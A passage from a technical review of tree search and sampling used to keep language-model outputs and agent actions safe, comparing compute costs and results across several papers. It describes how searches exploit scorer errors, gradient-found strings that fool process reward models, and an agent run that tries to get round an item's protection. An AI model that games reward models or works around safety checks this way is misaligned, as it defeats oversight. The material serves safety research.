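A program can also filter proposed actions without a sandbox or an explicit prediction, as *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. Before the task begins, the model writes three to five safety rules for it, such as "do not delete protected files". At each step, the model proposes several actions, then writes more by combining strong candidates and replacing weak ones with actions that use a different tool. GPT-4o picks the candidate it judges safest and most effective. If it judges all of them significantly unsafe, it returns −1 and the agent halts.

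The team tested LCO in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, so bad choices had no real-world effects. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the agent pursued its goal unsafely, counting failed attempts too.

| Agent model | No protection | Instruction to put safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.69% | 6.99% | 6.99% |
| GPT-4 | 22.22% | 16.23% | 6.99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.53% | 17.36% | 4.17% |
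| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.10% | 14.58% | 6.29% |

LCO left the agents' helpfulness scores roughly unchanged. A simple instruction did as well as LCO on GPT-3.5, but LCO was clearly better on the other three models. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of LCO's components gives rates of 2.08% for GPT-3.5 and 0.69% for GPT-4 under the full method. In a separate test of sample size, the unsafe rate fell from 8.57% with one candidate to 4.35% with three, and barely changed with five (4.29%).

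In one pair of runs that illustrates the intended effect, the user asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. Without LCO, the agent finds that one item is protected and tries to change its status to get around the protection. With LCO, the agent finds items it can't delete, stops and tells the user. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simulated tool gave the two runs different items and error messages, and the run with LCO never encountered a protected item.

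LCO fails when GPT-4o misses a hazard. On a set of choices that people had labelled, GPT-4o picked the right action 92.5% of the time. Some of its errors may have been overcautious rather than dangerous, but if errors were independent, it would get every choice right in only 46% of ten-step tasks. GPT-4o can also miss a hazard because its input doesn't show it. If the shop labels its purchase button "Continue", the action looks harmless unless the rest of the page shows what the button does.

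The program also has to repeat the check before every action, because an agent that can't press "Buy now" can still place the order through "Add to basket", "Checkout" and "Continue". The shopper can limit the damage from a missed hazard by removing her saved card before the agent starts. The purchase button would then open a payment form, which the agent can't complete without card details.

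## What branch-by-branch safety scoring costs

A search tree gives a safety scorer many more texts to rate than a single answer does. Suppose a beam search keeps four texts, tries four next tokens for each, and runs for 32 steps. The scorer has to rate 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 texts. With best-of-16, it rates only the 16 finished answers. A scorer that could rate all four continuations of a text in one call would need only 4 × 32 = 128 calls for the beam search.

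Best-of-16 requires more work from the generator, however, because it writes 16 full answers while the beam search extends only four texts. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives formulas for both generator steps and scorer calls. If every answer has T tokens, best-of-N takes N × T generator steps and N scorer calls. A beam search that keeps k texts, tries M candidates for each and scores them every s steps takes k × T generator steps and k × M × T / s scorer calls.

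| Method, for answers of 32 tokens | Generator steps | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 512 | 16 |
| Beam search, one call per child | 128 | 512 |
| Beam search, one call for all four children | 128 | 128 |
| Beam search, one call per child at every eighth step | 128 | 64 |

Counted this way, ordinary beam search makes 640 calls in total, about a fifth more than best-of-16. Looking ahead takes far more calls. If the program writes eight more tokens from each candidate before scoring it, the 512 becomes 512 × 9 = 4,608.

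The simplest way to save calls is to score less often. In a text search, a late alarm only wastes some work, so checking every eighth token may be good enough. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) also saves calls by extending a text in a single line until branching looks worthwhile, and it can put off scoring until then.

### Computation, delay and lost usefulness

These counts treat every call as equal, but calls differ greatly in how much compute they use. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A generator with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 billion operations per token, and a scorer with 1 billion needs 2 billion. The usual unit is the TFLOP, a trillion operations.

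Suppose the user's request is 100 tokens long. In the beam search above, the scorer processes an average of about 116 tokens per call, which takes 119 TFLOP over 512 calls. The generator uses only 2 TFLOP. Most of the scorer's work is repeated, because each text differs from its parent by a single token. If the scorer stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed in a *key-value cache*, it only has to process the new tokens, and its work drops to about 1 TFLOP.

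| Method | Generator | Scorer, rereading everything | Scorer, with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8.2 TFLOP | 4.2 TFLOP | 1.0 TFLOP |
| Beam search, one call per child | 2.0 TFLOP | 119 TFLOP | 1.0 TFLOP |

These figures exclude the initial processing of the request, which takes the same amount of compute for both methods. The beam search takes about ten times as much compute as best-of-16 without a cache, and about a third as much with one. Real savings will be smaller, because a scorer that gets its instructions after the text has to reprocess them on every call.

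Published measures of resource use can leave out the scorer. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) measures resource use by the number of tokens the search generates, even though a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores every new node. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) keeps resources measured in different units separate instead of adding them up, which makes it harder to overlook one.

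Delay depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, point out that best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, while beam search has to wait at every step until it has scored all its candidates. When *StarOR* (2026), which turns descriptions of optimisation problems into code, went from 2 parallel samples to 32, it used 16 times as many tokens, but the average time per problem rose only from 37 to 104 seconds.

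Huang and colleagues tested both methods on maths problems, with a small generator and a reward model nearly five times its size. Beam search was the most accurate method, but it used drastically more tokens and time than the others. They combine the three quantities in one formula:

utility = accuracy − λT · tokens − λL · seconds

The constants λT and λL set the penalty for each token and each second. If λT is 0 and λL is 0.01, a 40-second search with an accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.10, while a five-second method with an accuracy of 0.40 scores 0.35. Huang and colleagues train a small network to predict accuracy for each question, so that the program can choose a method that uses little compute for some questions and one that uses more for others.

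Users may feel the delay more than you would expect from these numbers. An ordinary chat product shows the first words almost at once, but a program that hides every branch shows nothing until the search has finished. An agent that searches before each of ten actions makes its user wait through ten searches.

A safety search also reduces usefulness, which the formula would need another term to include. False alarms remove some good answers, and selecting for safety can make the remaining ones worse. A developer can measure this loss only by running the search on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

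### SAFFRON-1

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how much compute it takes to search for safe answers. It used Llama 3 8B to generate answers of at most 32 tokens and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier from Meta, to score safety. It tested the searches against an attack that fixes the answer's opening words.

They began by making two existing searches explore more.

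| Search | Computation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 2 children per node | 122 TFLOP | 0.781 |
| Beam search, 4 children per node | 320 TFLOP | 0.562 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, no lookahead | 81 TFLOP | 0.906 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, two steps of lookahead | 87 TFLOP | 0.875 |

Doubling the number of children made beam search considerably safer, but multiplied its computation by 2.6. Qiu and colleagues blame the repeated calls to the scorer and call the problem the "exploration–efficiency dilemma". The evidence in this table is limited, because all four success rates are multiples of 1/32 and the test therefore apparently used 32 prompts. If so, lookahead added one success and the extra children added seven.

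Qiu and colleagues also claim that more exploration makes a search less efficient, based on the score

log( limit / computation ) / attack success rate

where the limit is an upper bound on computation that they set at 500 TFLOP for beam search. Two children score 1.80 and four score 0.80. But with a limit of 5,000 TFLOP, the scores would be 4.75 and 4.89, and four children would be more efficient. The claim therefore depends on the choice of limit. Their comparison with best-of-N doesn't have this problem. At about 90 TFLOP, best-of-N had an attack success rate of about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for beam search and 0.8 for Monte Carlo tree search.

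Their solution is a scorer that rates all the children of a node in one call. An ordinary scorer has to read "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is easiest" separately. Their *multifurcation reward model* reads "Robbing is" once and returns a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. Each number predicts the score that the text would get with that token added. If R is the ordinary scorer, M is the new one, s is the text and a is a possible next token, then

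M(s)ₐ ≈ R(s followed by a)

A language model already produces one number per token when it predicts the next word, so the design needs little change.

SAFFRON-1 uses this model in a beam search. At each step, the program takes the generator's most likely next tokens, up to about 80% of the total probability, and keeps the N continuations with the highest predicted safety. The generator's probabilities determine which tokens are eligible but don't affect the ranking, so a useless token ranks above a useful one if its predicted safety is slightly higher.

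For training, Qiu and colleagues started from Llama Guard itself. They had it score the prefixes of conversations in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which gave them about 4 million scores. They then trained the new model to minimise

( M(s)ₐ − R(s followed by a) )²

where a is the token that actually came next in the conversation. A conversation that contains "Robbing is illegal" provides a target for "illegal" but none for "easiest" or any other token. Scoring every possible next token would have given the model more to learn from, but it would have required the very calls that they wanted to avoid. Most of the trained model's predictions were within one point of Llama Guard's scores, which ranged from −10 to +10.

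Qiu and colleagues prove that if a token never occurs in the training conversations, training does not change one of the parameters used to compute its score, so the score is unreliable. They give all such tokens a score of minus infinity, which prevents the search from choosing them. Their example is a token from a language other than English, so the ban could keep the program from answering properly in some languages. This loss of usefulness would not show up in tests in English.

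The last component is a shared key-value cache. Sibling branches have most of their text in common, but an ordinary cache stores separate entries for each branch. SAFFRON-1 keeps its entries in a *trie*, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share the entries for that beginning. Four texts of 132 tokens that share their first 100 need 4 × 132 = 528 entries in separate caches, but only 100 + 4 × 32 = 228 in a trie. The model also processes the shared part only once.

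Qiu and colleagues then compared the methods on two sets of harmful requests, giving each method the same average computation as best-of-32. The table shows attack success rates.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

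SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to bring the attack success rate down to about 0.4, while the best of the other methods needed about 190. More searching continued to lower the rate, but by less each time. On HEx-PHI, the rate was 0.827 when the program held one text, 0.497 with 16, 0.382 with 32 and 0.336 with 64, so about a third of the attacks still succeeded against the widest search.

Qiu and colleagues say that SAFFRON-1 beat best-of-N even when best-of-N had the shared cache, but they don't say whether beam search and Monte Carlo tree search had it too. As the worked example above shows, a cache can determine whether beam search uses more or less compute than best-of-N. They also argue that tree search does badly because safety questions have no fixed answer, so the program can't take a majority vote. But best-of-N can't take one either, so this doesn't explain why best-of-N did better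 than tree search.

A larger gap is that Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded, either in the paper and its appendix or on their project page. They say only that a separate language model typically does this job. If the judge was Llama Guard, SAFFRON-1 selected its answers using an imitation of the model that graded them, which would make it look safer than it is.

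Qiu and colleagues also report no tests on harmless requests. Their examples of helpful replies, such as one that directs a suicidal user to a crisis hotline, all respond to dangerous requests. SAFFRON-1 may also refuse harmless requests or mangle its answers to them, and its low attack success rate does not measure this.

### Why RAIN found search cheaper than sampling

RAIN's results seem to contradict this, because its search beat choosing among 500 finished answers. Li and colleagues report that the search took 4.36 times as long as writing a single answer with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. They treat 500 samples as taking 500 times as long as one, though running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

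RAIN reduces computation by adding several tokens per node and ending each search early when the leading candidate scores well. Harmless text therefore needs little searching, which fits Li and colleagues' observation that the overhead shrinks as models become safer. RAIN also shares each score with similar siblings, so each evaluation provides more information. Removing this feature raised the attack success rate from 19% to 22% in a test on LLaMA-2-chat 13B.

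The baselines for the two searches also differed. In RAIN's comparison, the generator picked the answer it preferred from the 500. If it used the same verdicts as in the search, each answer had an average score of −1, 0 or +1, and hundreds would have tied for first. More samples add little when the scorer can't rank them. Llama Guard gives finer scores, so best-of-N had a better chance in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

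Answer length probably matters too. Suppose an attacked model has an independent 50% chance of staying harmless in each 32-token passage, and a perfect scorer checks the result. If the answer is one passage long, best-of-32 almost certainly finds a harmless one. If it is eight passages long, each answer has a 0.4% chance of being entirely harmless, and best-of-32 finds a harmless one 12% of the time. A search that tries four versions of each passage and keeps a harmless one succeeds 60% of the time, and it generates only as much text as four full answers. Qiu and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, which is the case that most favors best-of-N.

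The two studies' results are more consistent than their comparisons suggest, because SAFFRON-1 is itself a tree search that beats best-of-N. Both studies got good results by making fewer compute-heavy evaluations, and neither supports scoring every token with a separate full call.

### When the evaluator is too weak to justify the search

The evidence from mathematics and programming is less favourable to tree search. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) compared tree search with re-ranking, a form of best-of-N, on database queries and grade-school maths. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because the program kept completing partial answers to score them.

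One study tested how accurate an evaluator has to be by simulating evaluators that started from the correct score but reversed it a set share of the time. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and began to do better at about 90%. Among the real evaluators, GPT-4 Turbo told correct programs from wrong ones 94% of the time in maths but only about 76% of the time on database queries.

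The 90% accuracy threshold may not apply to judging harm. RAIN worked well on LLaMA 30B with a self-evaluation accuracy of 81%, although that figure measures agreement with GPT-4, while the threshold is for picking the better of two programs. A search for harmless text can tolerate more mistakes than a search for a database query, because a request can have many harmless answers but a query usually has to be exactly right.

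Newer measurements still show little benefit from searching with a weak evaluator. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a process reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter maths model through 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 solved 72.7%, the best beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens.

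Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the step scores. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Early pruning saves the most work, but it relies on the least reliable scores. Safety scores could also be less reliable at early steps.

Search can still improve accuracy for users willing to wait. *DynaAct* (2025) reports time per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, using a machine with eight GPUs. A single answer took 1.68 seconds and was right 45.4% of the time. A majority vote over 16 answers took 26.88 seconds and reached 52.0%. Three versions of Monte Carlo tree search took between 55 and 65 seconds and reached between 51.6% and 61.0%, and DynaAct was the most accurate.

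The majority vote's time is exactly 16 times that of one answer, so it seems to have been calculated as if the model wrote the answers one after another. Writing them in parallel would have made the vote much faster, but the tree search would still have had to wait between steps. Wei and colleagues name computation and reward quality as the two major bottlenecks of tree search, and limited parallelism makes the computation bottleneck worse.

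### The price of checking a single answer

The main alternative is to check only the answer the user will see. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system of this kind, which also checks the user's prompt. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that needs much less computation. They started with a more computationally demanding classifier that reads each answer together with the request, then reduced the computation in two stages. First, they had a small classifier read everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a larger one that needs about three times as much computation. This takes about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the larger classifier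 on everything. More efficient models and software provided the remaining savings.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations. The generator already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open models from Google, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

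| System | Computation, with the earlier design at 100 | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the computation used by the earlier classifiers, not by the guarded model. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the guarded model's computation, the new one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the guarded models have changed since 2025. The production system also refuses slightly more requests than the two-classifier version, so some of the saving in computation made it slightly less useful.

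No published safety search comes close to this overhead. RAIN takes about four times as long as an ordinary answer, and SAFFRON-1's comparison gave every method the compute needed to generate 32 answers. Pruning can offset some of the overhead if it prevents the generator from writing enough text. A 1-billion-parameter scorer that reads each new token once adds about an eighth to the work of an 8-billion-parameter generator, so pruning has to prevent more than a ninth of the text to reduce the total work. It won't prevent that much on ordinary traffic, where almost every request is harmless.

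A program that already uses tree search for other reasons could apply the same two-stage design to its nodes. A probe could score every node with little extra computation, and a larger classifier could check only the nodes it flagged. Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the larger classifier. At that rate, a tree of 80 nodes would need four or five calls to the larger classifier instead of 80. But the probe was trained on complete exchanges, and nobody has reported how well it would compare sibling branches that share most of their text.

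Other programs would use less compute if they searched only when an ordinary answer fails its check, in line with Wei and colleagues' call for search that the program activates selectively. Suppose a full search takes 100 times as much compute as one answer. Searching on the 5.5% of requests that the probe flags would raise average compute to 1 + 0.055 × 100 = 6.5 times that of a single answer. Searching only on the 0.05% that the complete system would refuse would raise it to 1.05 times. Some users would then get a useful answer instead of a refusal, and nearly everyone else would get an answer without extra delay.

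## How search exploits a scorer's errors

Extra search uses more compute and can also make the answers worse. Every scorer rates some texts too highly, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring texts picks these more often than a random choice would. *Over-optimisation* occurs when a program selects so strongly on an imperfect score that the true quality of its choices falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

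### When more samples make best-of-N worse

Suppose a model's ordinary answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and a scorer ranks them perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 is worthless text that the scorer ranks above everything else. The best of N ordinary answers has average quality N / (N + 1), and the chance that none of the N answers is worthless is 0.999ᴺ. Multiplying these gives the average quality of the answer that best-of-N returns.

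| N | Chance of returning worthless text | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. If it rises and then falls, they call the value of N at the peak the *hacking threshold*, which is 31 in this example.

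The same pattern appears in real systems. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered grade-school maths problems and a reward model chose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

There is a limit to how far best-of-N can go, because it can only return answers that the model itself writes. It can make any given answer at most N times as likely. A common measure of the overall shift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer that best-of-N might return, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and then averages over the answers returned. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the upper bound

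log N − (N − 1) / N

The bound follows from ranking all possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of N samples has density N · uᴺ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/N for the best of N samples. The bound is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The true divergence is smaller when the model has few distinct answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that in hand-picked examples of this kind, the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing.

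Best-of-N can make a rare answer much more likely even though the bound on the divergence grows slowly, because the divergence is an average. With N = 100, the worthless text in the example becomes 95 times as likely.

### Why a tree repeats the error at every level

Tree search selects at every level instead of once at the end like best-of-N, and the effects multiply. A search that samples four next steps at each of 20 levels and keeps the highest-scoring one can make a particular answer up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely. The bound on the divergence applies at each level, so the total bound is 20 × (log 4 − 3/4), or 12.7. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text, but its bound is 0.64. Best-of-N would need about 900,000 complete answers to reach 12.7.

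Tree search can find rare good answers without generating much text if the scores are right, but scoring errors can lead it just as efficiently to rare answers that the scorer overrates.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) mathematically analyzes beam search with a process reward model. The paper treats each score as the true value of the partial answer plus a consistent bias and a random error. A partial answer is *viable* if it can still lead to a correct solution. A search that keeps one partial answer per level goes wrong as soon as a dead end outscores every viable candidate.

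Suppose the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an error-free scorer would give viable candidates 2 points more than dead ends.

| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Chance that a dead end scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 33% |
| 1 | 99 | 68% |
| 10 | 90 | 7% |

Sampling more candidates helps if the generator finds more viable ones, and hurts if it mostly adds dead ends. The same scorer is therefore much more likely to choose a dead end when the generator is weak. The risk also compounds with depth, because a dead end has no viable descendants. If the chance of a wrong choice is 33% at each level, the search stays on a viable path through five levels only 14% of the time.

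A wider beam helps because it fails only when dead ends fill it. Joo and Klabjan show that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Similarly, they argue that Monte Carlo tree search may reduce the scorer's errors but still favours the candidate whose error raises its score the most.

### Unsafe branches that survive the filter

A safety search applies two scores, and the harm from errors in them depends on how the scores interact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 branches are unsafe, and the safety scorer cuts 95 of these and none of the safe ones. That leaves 900 safe branches and 5 unsafe ones, so 0.55% of the survivors are unsafe. The evaluator then chooses which survivor to return.

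| Number of survivors | Evaluator is indifferent to safety | Evaluator always prefers an unsafe survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 42.5% |

The last column is the chance that at least one of n survivors is unsafe, 1 − (1 − 5/905)ⁿ. With 100 survivors, that chance is 42.5%, and the program returns unsafe answers about four times as often as the model would if it wrote a single answer with no safety scorer. A scorer that missed a tenth as many unsafe branches would reduce the 42.5% to 5.4%, but a search ten times as wide would cancel the improvement.

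Real evaluators will usually fall between the two columns, and closer to the last column on harmful requests if they reward detail. A developer can test this by labelling the survivors in a sample of trees as safe or unsafe and checking whether the unsafe ones get higher task scores. If they do, widening the search is risky even with a good safety scorer.

The calculation also assumes that the survivors are independent, but siblings are not. Suppose the 100 survivors form ten families of ten, and each family is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The evaluator then has only ten independent chances to find an unsafe one, so the figure drops from 42.5% to 5.4%. If all 100 survivors share the passage that makes them safe or unsafe, it drops to 0.55%. But if that passage is unsafe, every survivor is unsafe, and even a perfect evaluator cannot choose a safe one.

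The scorer's mistakes may also cluster on particular requests. Suppose it catches every unsafe branch for 90% of requests but only half of them for the other 10%, so its average is still 95%. With 100 survivors and an evaluator that prefers unsafe ones, the overall rate of unsafe answers is about 10%, well below 42.5%. But for the difficult 10% of requests, the search returns an unsafe answer more than 99% of the time. A user who wants harmful answers can look for those requests and repeat them.

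A tree does have an advantage here, because it can recheck a harmful passage at every later level. If a scorer independently missed 5% of harmful nodes at each check, about one harmful branch in 8,000 would pass three checks. But its misses, like its false alarms, will tend to repeat from one check to the next.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether selecting at every step still helps as the search grows. They compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

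Either a value function or a process reward model guided the search. The generator is DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| Problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
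|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search was better when the program produced one solution and worse when it produced 32. It generally fell further behind on harder problems, where people most want search to help. With the value function, the gap at Level 5 was even wider when the training data contained no problems that hard. Guided search also had the larger budget in these comparisons, because it generated eight candidates per step for every solution it finished.

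Yu, Li and Wang examined the problems that search with the value function failed to solve. In 77 to 89% of these failures, the generator had produced a viable partial solution that the program then discarded. Choosing candidates partly at random, while still favoring those with higher scores, improved the selection step by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On the harder problems, nearly random selection did better than selection that closely followed the scores.

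Coverage is a generous measure, because it counts a problem as solved even if the program cannot identify the correct one among its 32 solutions. That is fair for theorem proving, where a proof checker can pick it out, but a safety search has no such checker, so repeated sampling could have a smaller advantage there. When Cinquin and colleagues compared methods that return a single answer, best-of-8 and the better tree searches had similar accuracy.

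Their results also show how much accuracy a scorer can lose when choosing the final solution. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, but best-of-8 chose a correct one on only 72.7%. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished node in the tree, did worst at 46.0%, though it also finished fewer solutions than the other methods. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter generators. Better scorers should delay the decline, and experiments with simulated evaluators by Chen, White and colleagues suggest that tree search becomes worthwhile when the evaluator is about 90% accurate.

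### Blind spots in process reward models

The errors described so far were accidental. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for text that would mislead a process reward model. They tested two families of open models for mathematics, Skywork and Qwen.

Harmless changes to solutions, such as rephrasing a step, barely moved the scores. But Qwen's model still gave most solutions a high score when they were paired with unrelated questions. Skywork's model detected the mismatch but was less good at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

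Next, they used the models' own gradients to find strings of tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems that weren't used to find it. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model was much harder to mislead, with scores reaching only 0.35.

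The attack failed completely on Qwen's model, and Tiwari and colleagues think this is because the model gives a solution the score of its worst step. Under this rule, adding reassuring text can't hide a bad step. This is a reason for a safety search to judge a path by its most harmful node, although that wouldn't help if the scorer misjudges the node even in isolation.

### Go programs and the limits of deeper search

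The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that search can fail to correct a scorer's blind spot. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, uses one neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from each position. Monte Carlo tree search combines these estimates before every move. With a few thousand *visits* (simulations) per move, KataGo plays far better than any human.

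*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. It otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. Yet it won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

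More search helped KataGo, but slowly. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A likely reason is that search corrects a network only when it reaches positions the network judges correctly. KataGo's network misjudged the circular group at almost every stage, so branches that stopped before the capture all returned the same wrong estimate.

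*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won when the defending program used 65,536 visits per move.

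| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 42% |
| Different network design | 78% |

Each defence that was trained on attacks worked well against those attacks. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and training the final adversary took 26% as much computation as training KataGo. Training another adversary took less than 5%, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. Search and adversarial training therefore made attacks harder but not impossible.

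These results are a warning about value functions in general, but the comparison between Go and text search is limited. In Go, the adversary chooses half of the moves and gets a clear signal when it wins. In an ordinary text search, nobody is trying to defeat the scorer, and the search runs into the scorer's errors by chance. The comparison is closer when a user tries many prompts to find one that gets past a safety scorer, or when a developer trains the generator on the scorer's ratings.

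### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection is to stop searching before true quality starts to decline. Because true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, a developer can look for the peak by trying different values of N on a sample with reliable labels. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, does this using both the scorer's ratings and the true ones.

But the N with the best average quality may not be safe enough. In the first example, average quality peaks at N = 31, where 3.1% of the returned answers are worthless. If those answers were dangerous instead, a developer would want a much smaller N, even if it lowered average quality.

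Another option is to *hedge*, or rely less on small differences in score. In *soft best-of-N*, the program picks an answer at random, with each answer's chance proportional to e^(λ × score). Suppose 99 safe answers have equal scores and one unsafe answer scores a point higher. With λ = 0, the program ignores the scores and picks the unsafe answer 1% of the time. That chance rises to 7% with λ = 2 and 60% with λ = 5, and it approaches 100% as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues find that a well-chosen λ can avoid the decline. However, hedging also makes the program less likely to pick an answer that really is better.

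In a tree, the program can hedge by keeping branches that differ from one another. Joo and Klabjan reason that a scorer will probably make similar errors on similar texts, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. Their method gives each possible set of branches the value

sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities)

where B reflects how far the scorer might be wrong. The second sum covers every pairing of branches in the set, including each branch with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical branches and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

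Suppose B is 1 and the program can keep two of three branches. Two near-copies score 3.0 and 2.9, and an unrelated branch scores 2.5. The two near-copies have a combined value of 5.9 − √4 = 3.9, while the best branch and the unrelated one have a combined value of 5.5 − √2 = 4.1. The program therefore keeps the unrelated branch and drops the near-copy that scored 2.9. Joo and Klabjan report that this method improved guided search by 17 to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. Variety has a drawback in a safety search, since it may preserve an unusual harmful branch that a narrower beam would have dropped.

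An *ensemble* of several scorers is another way to hedge. The program can act on the lowest score, so a text has to mislead every scorer to score well. Tiwari and colleagues found that the Skywork and Qwen models had different weaknesses, which gives some reason for optimism. But scorers can also share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won a few games against two other superhuman programs, and a human expert who had learned its strategy beat several superhuman programs.

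The benefit depends heavily on this overlap. In the survivor example, suppose a second safety scorer also misses 5% of unsafe branches. The 42.5% for 100 survivors falls to about 3% if the two scorers' errors are independent, but only to 24% if the second scorer misses half of the unsafe branches that the first one missed.

A program can also lower the scores of texts that are unfamiliar to the scorer. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the generator. The network's predictions are worse on unusual answers, so the program subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The table gives accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512.

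| Test set | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
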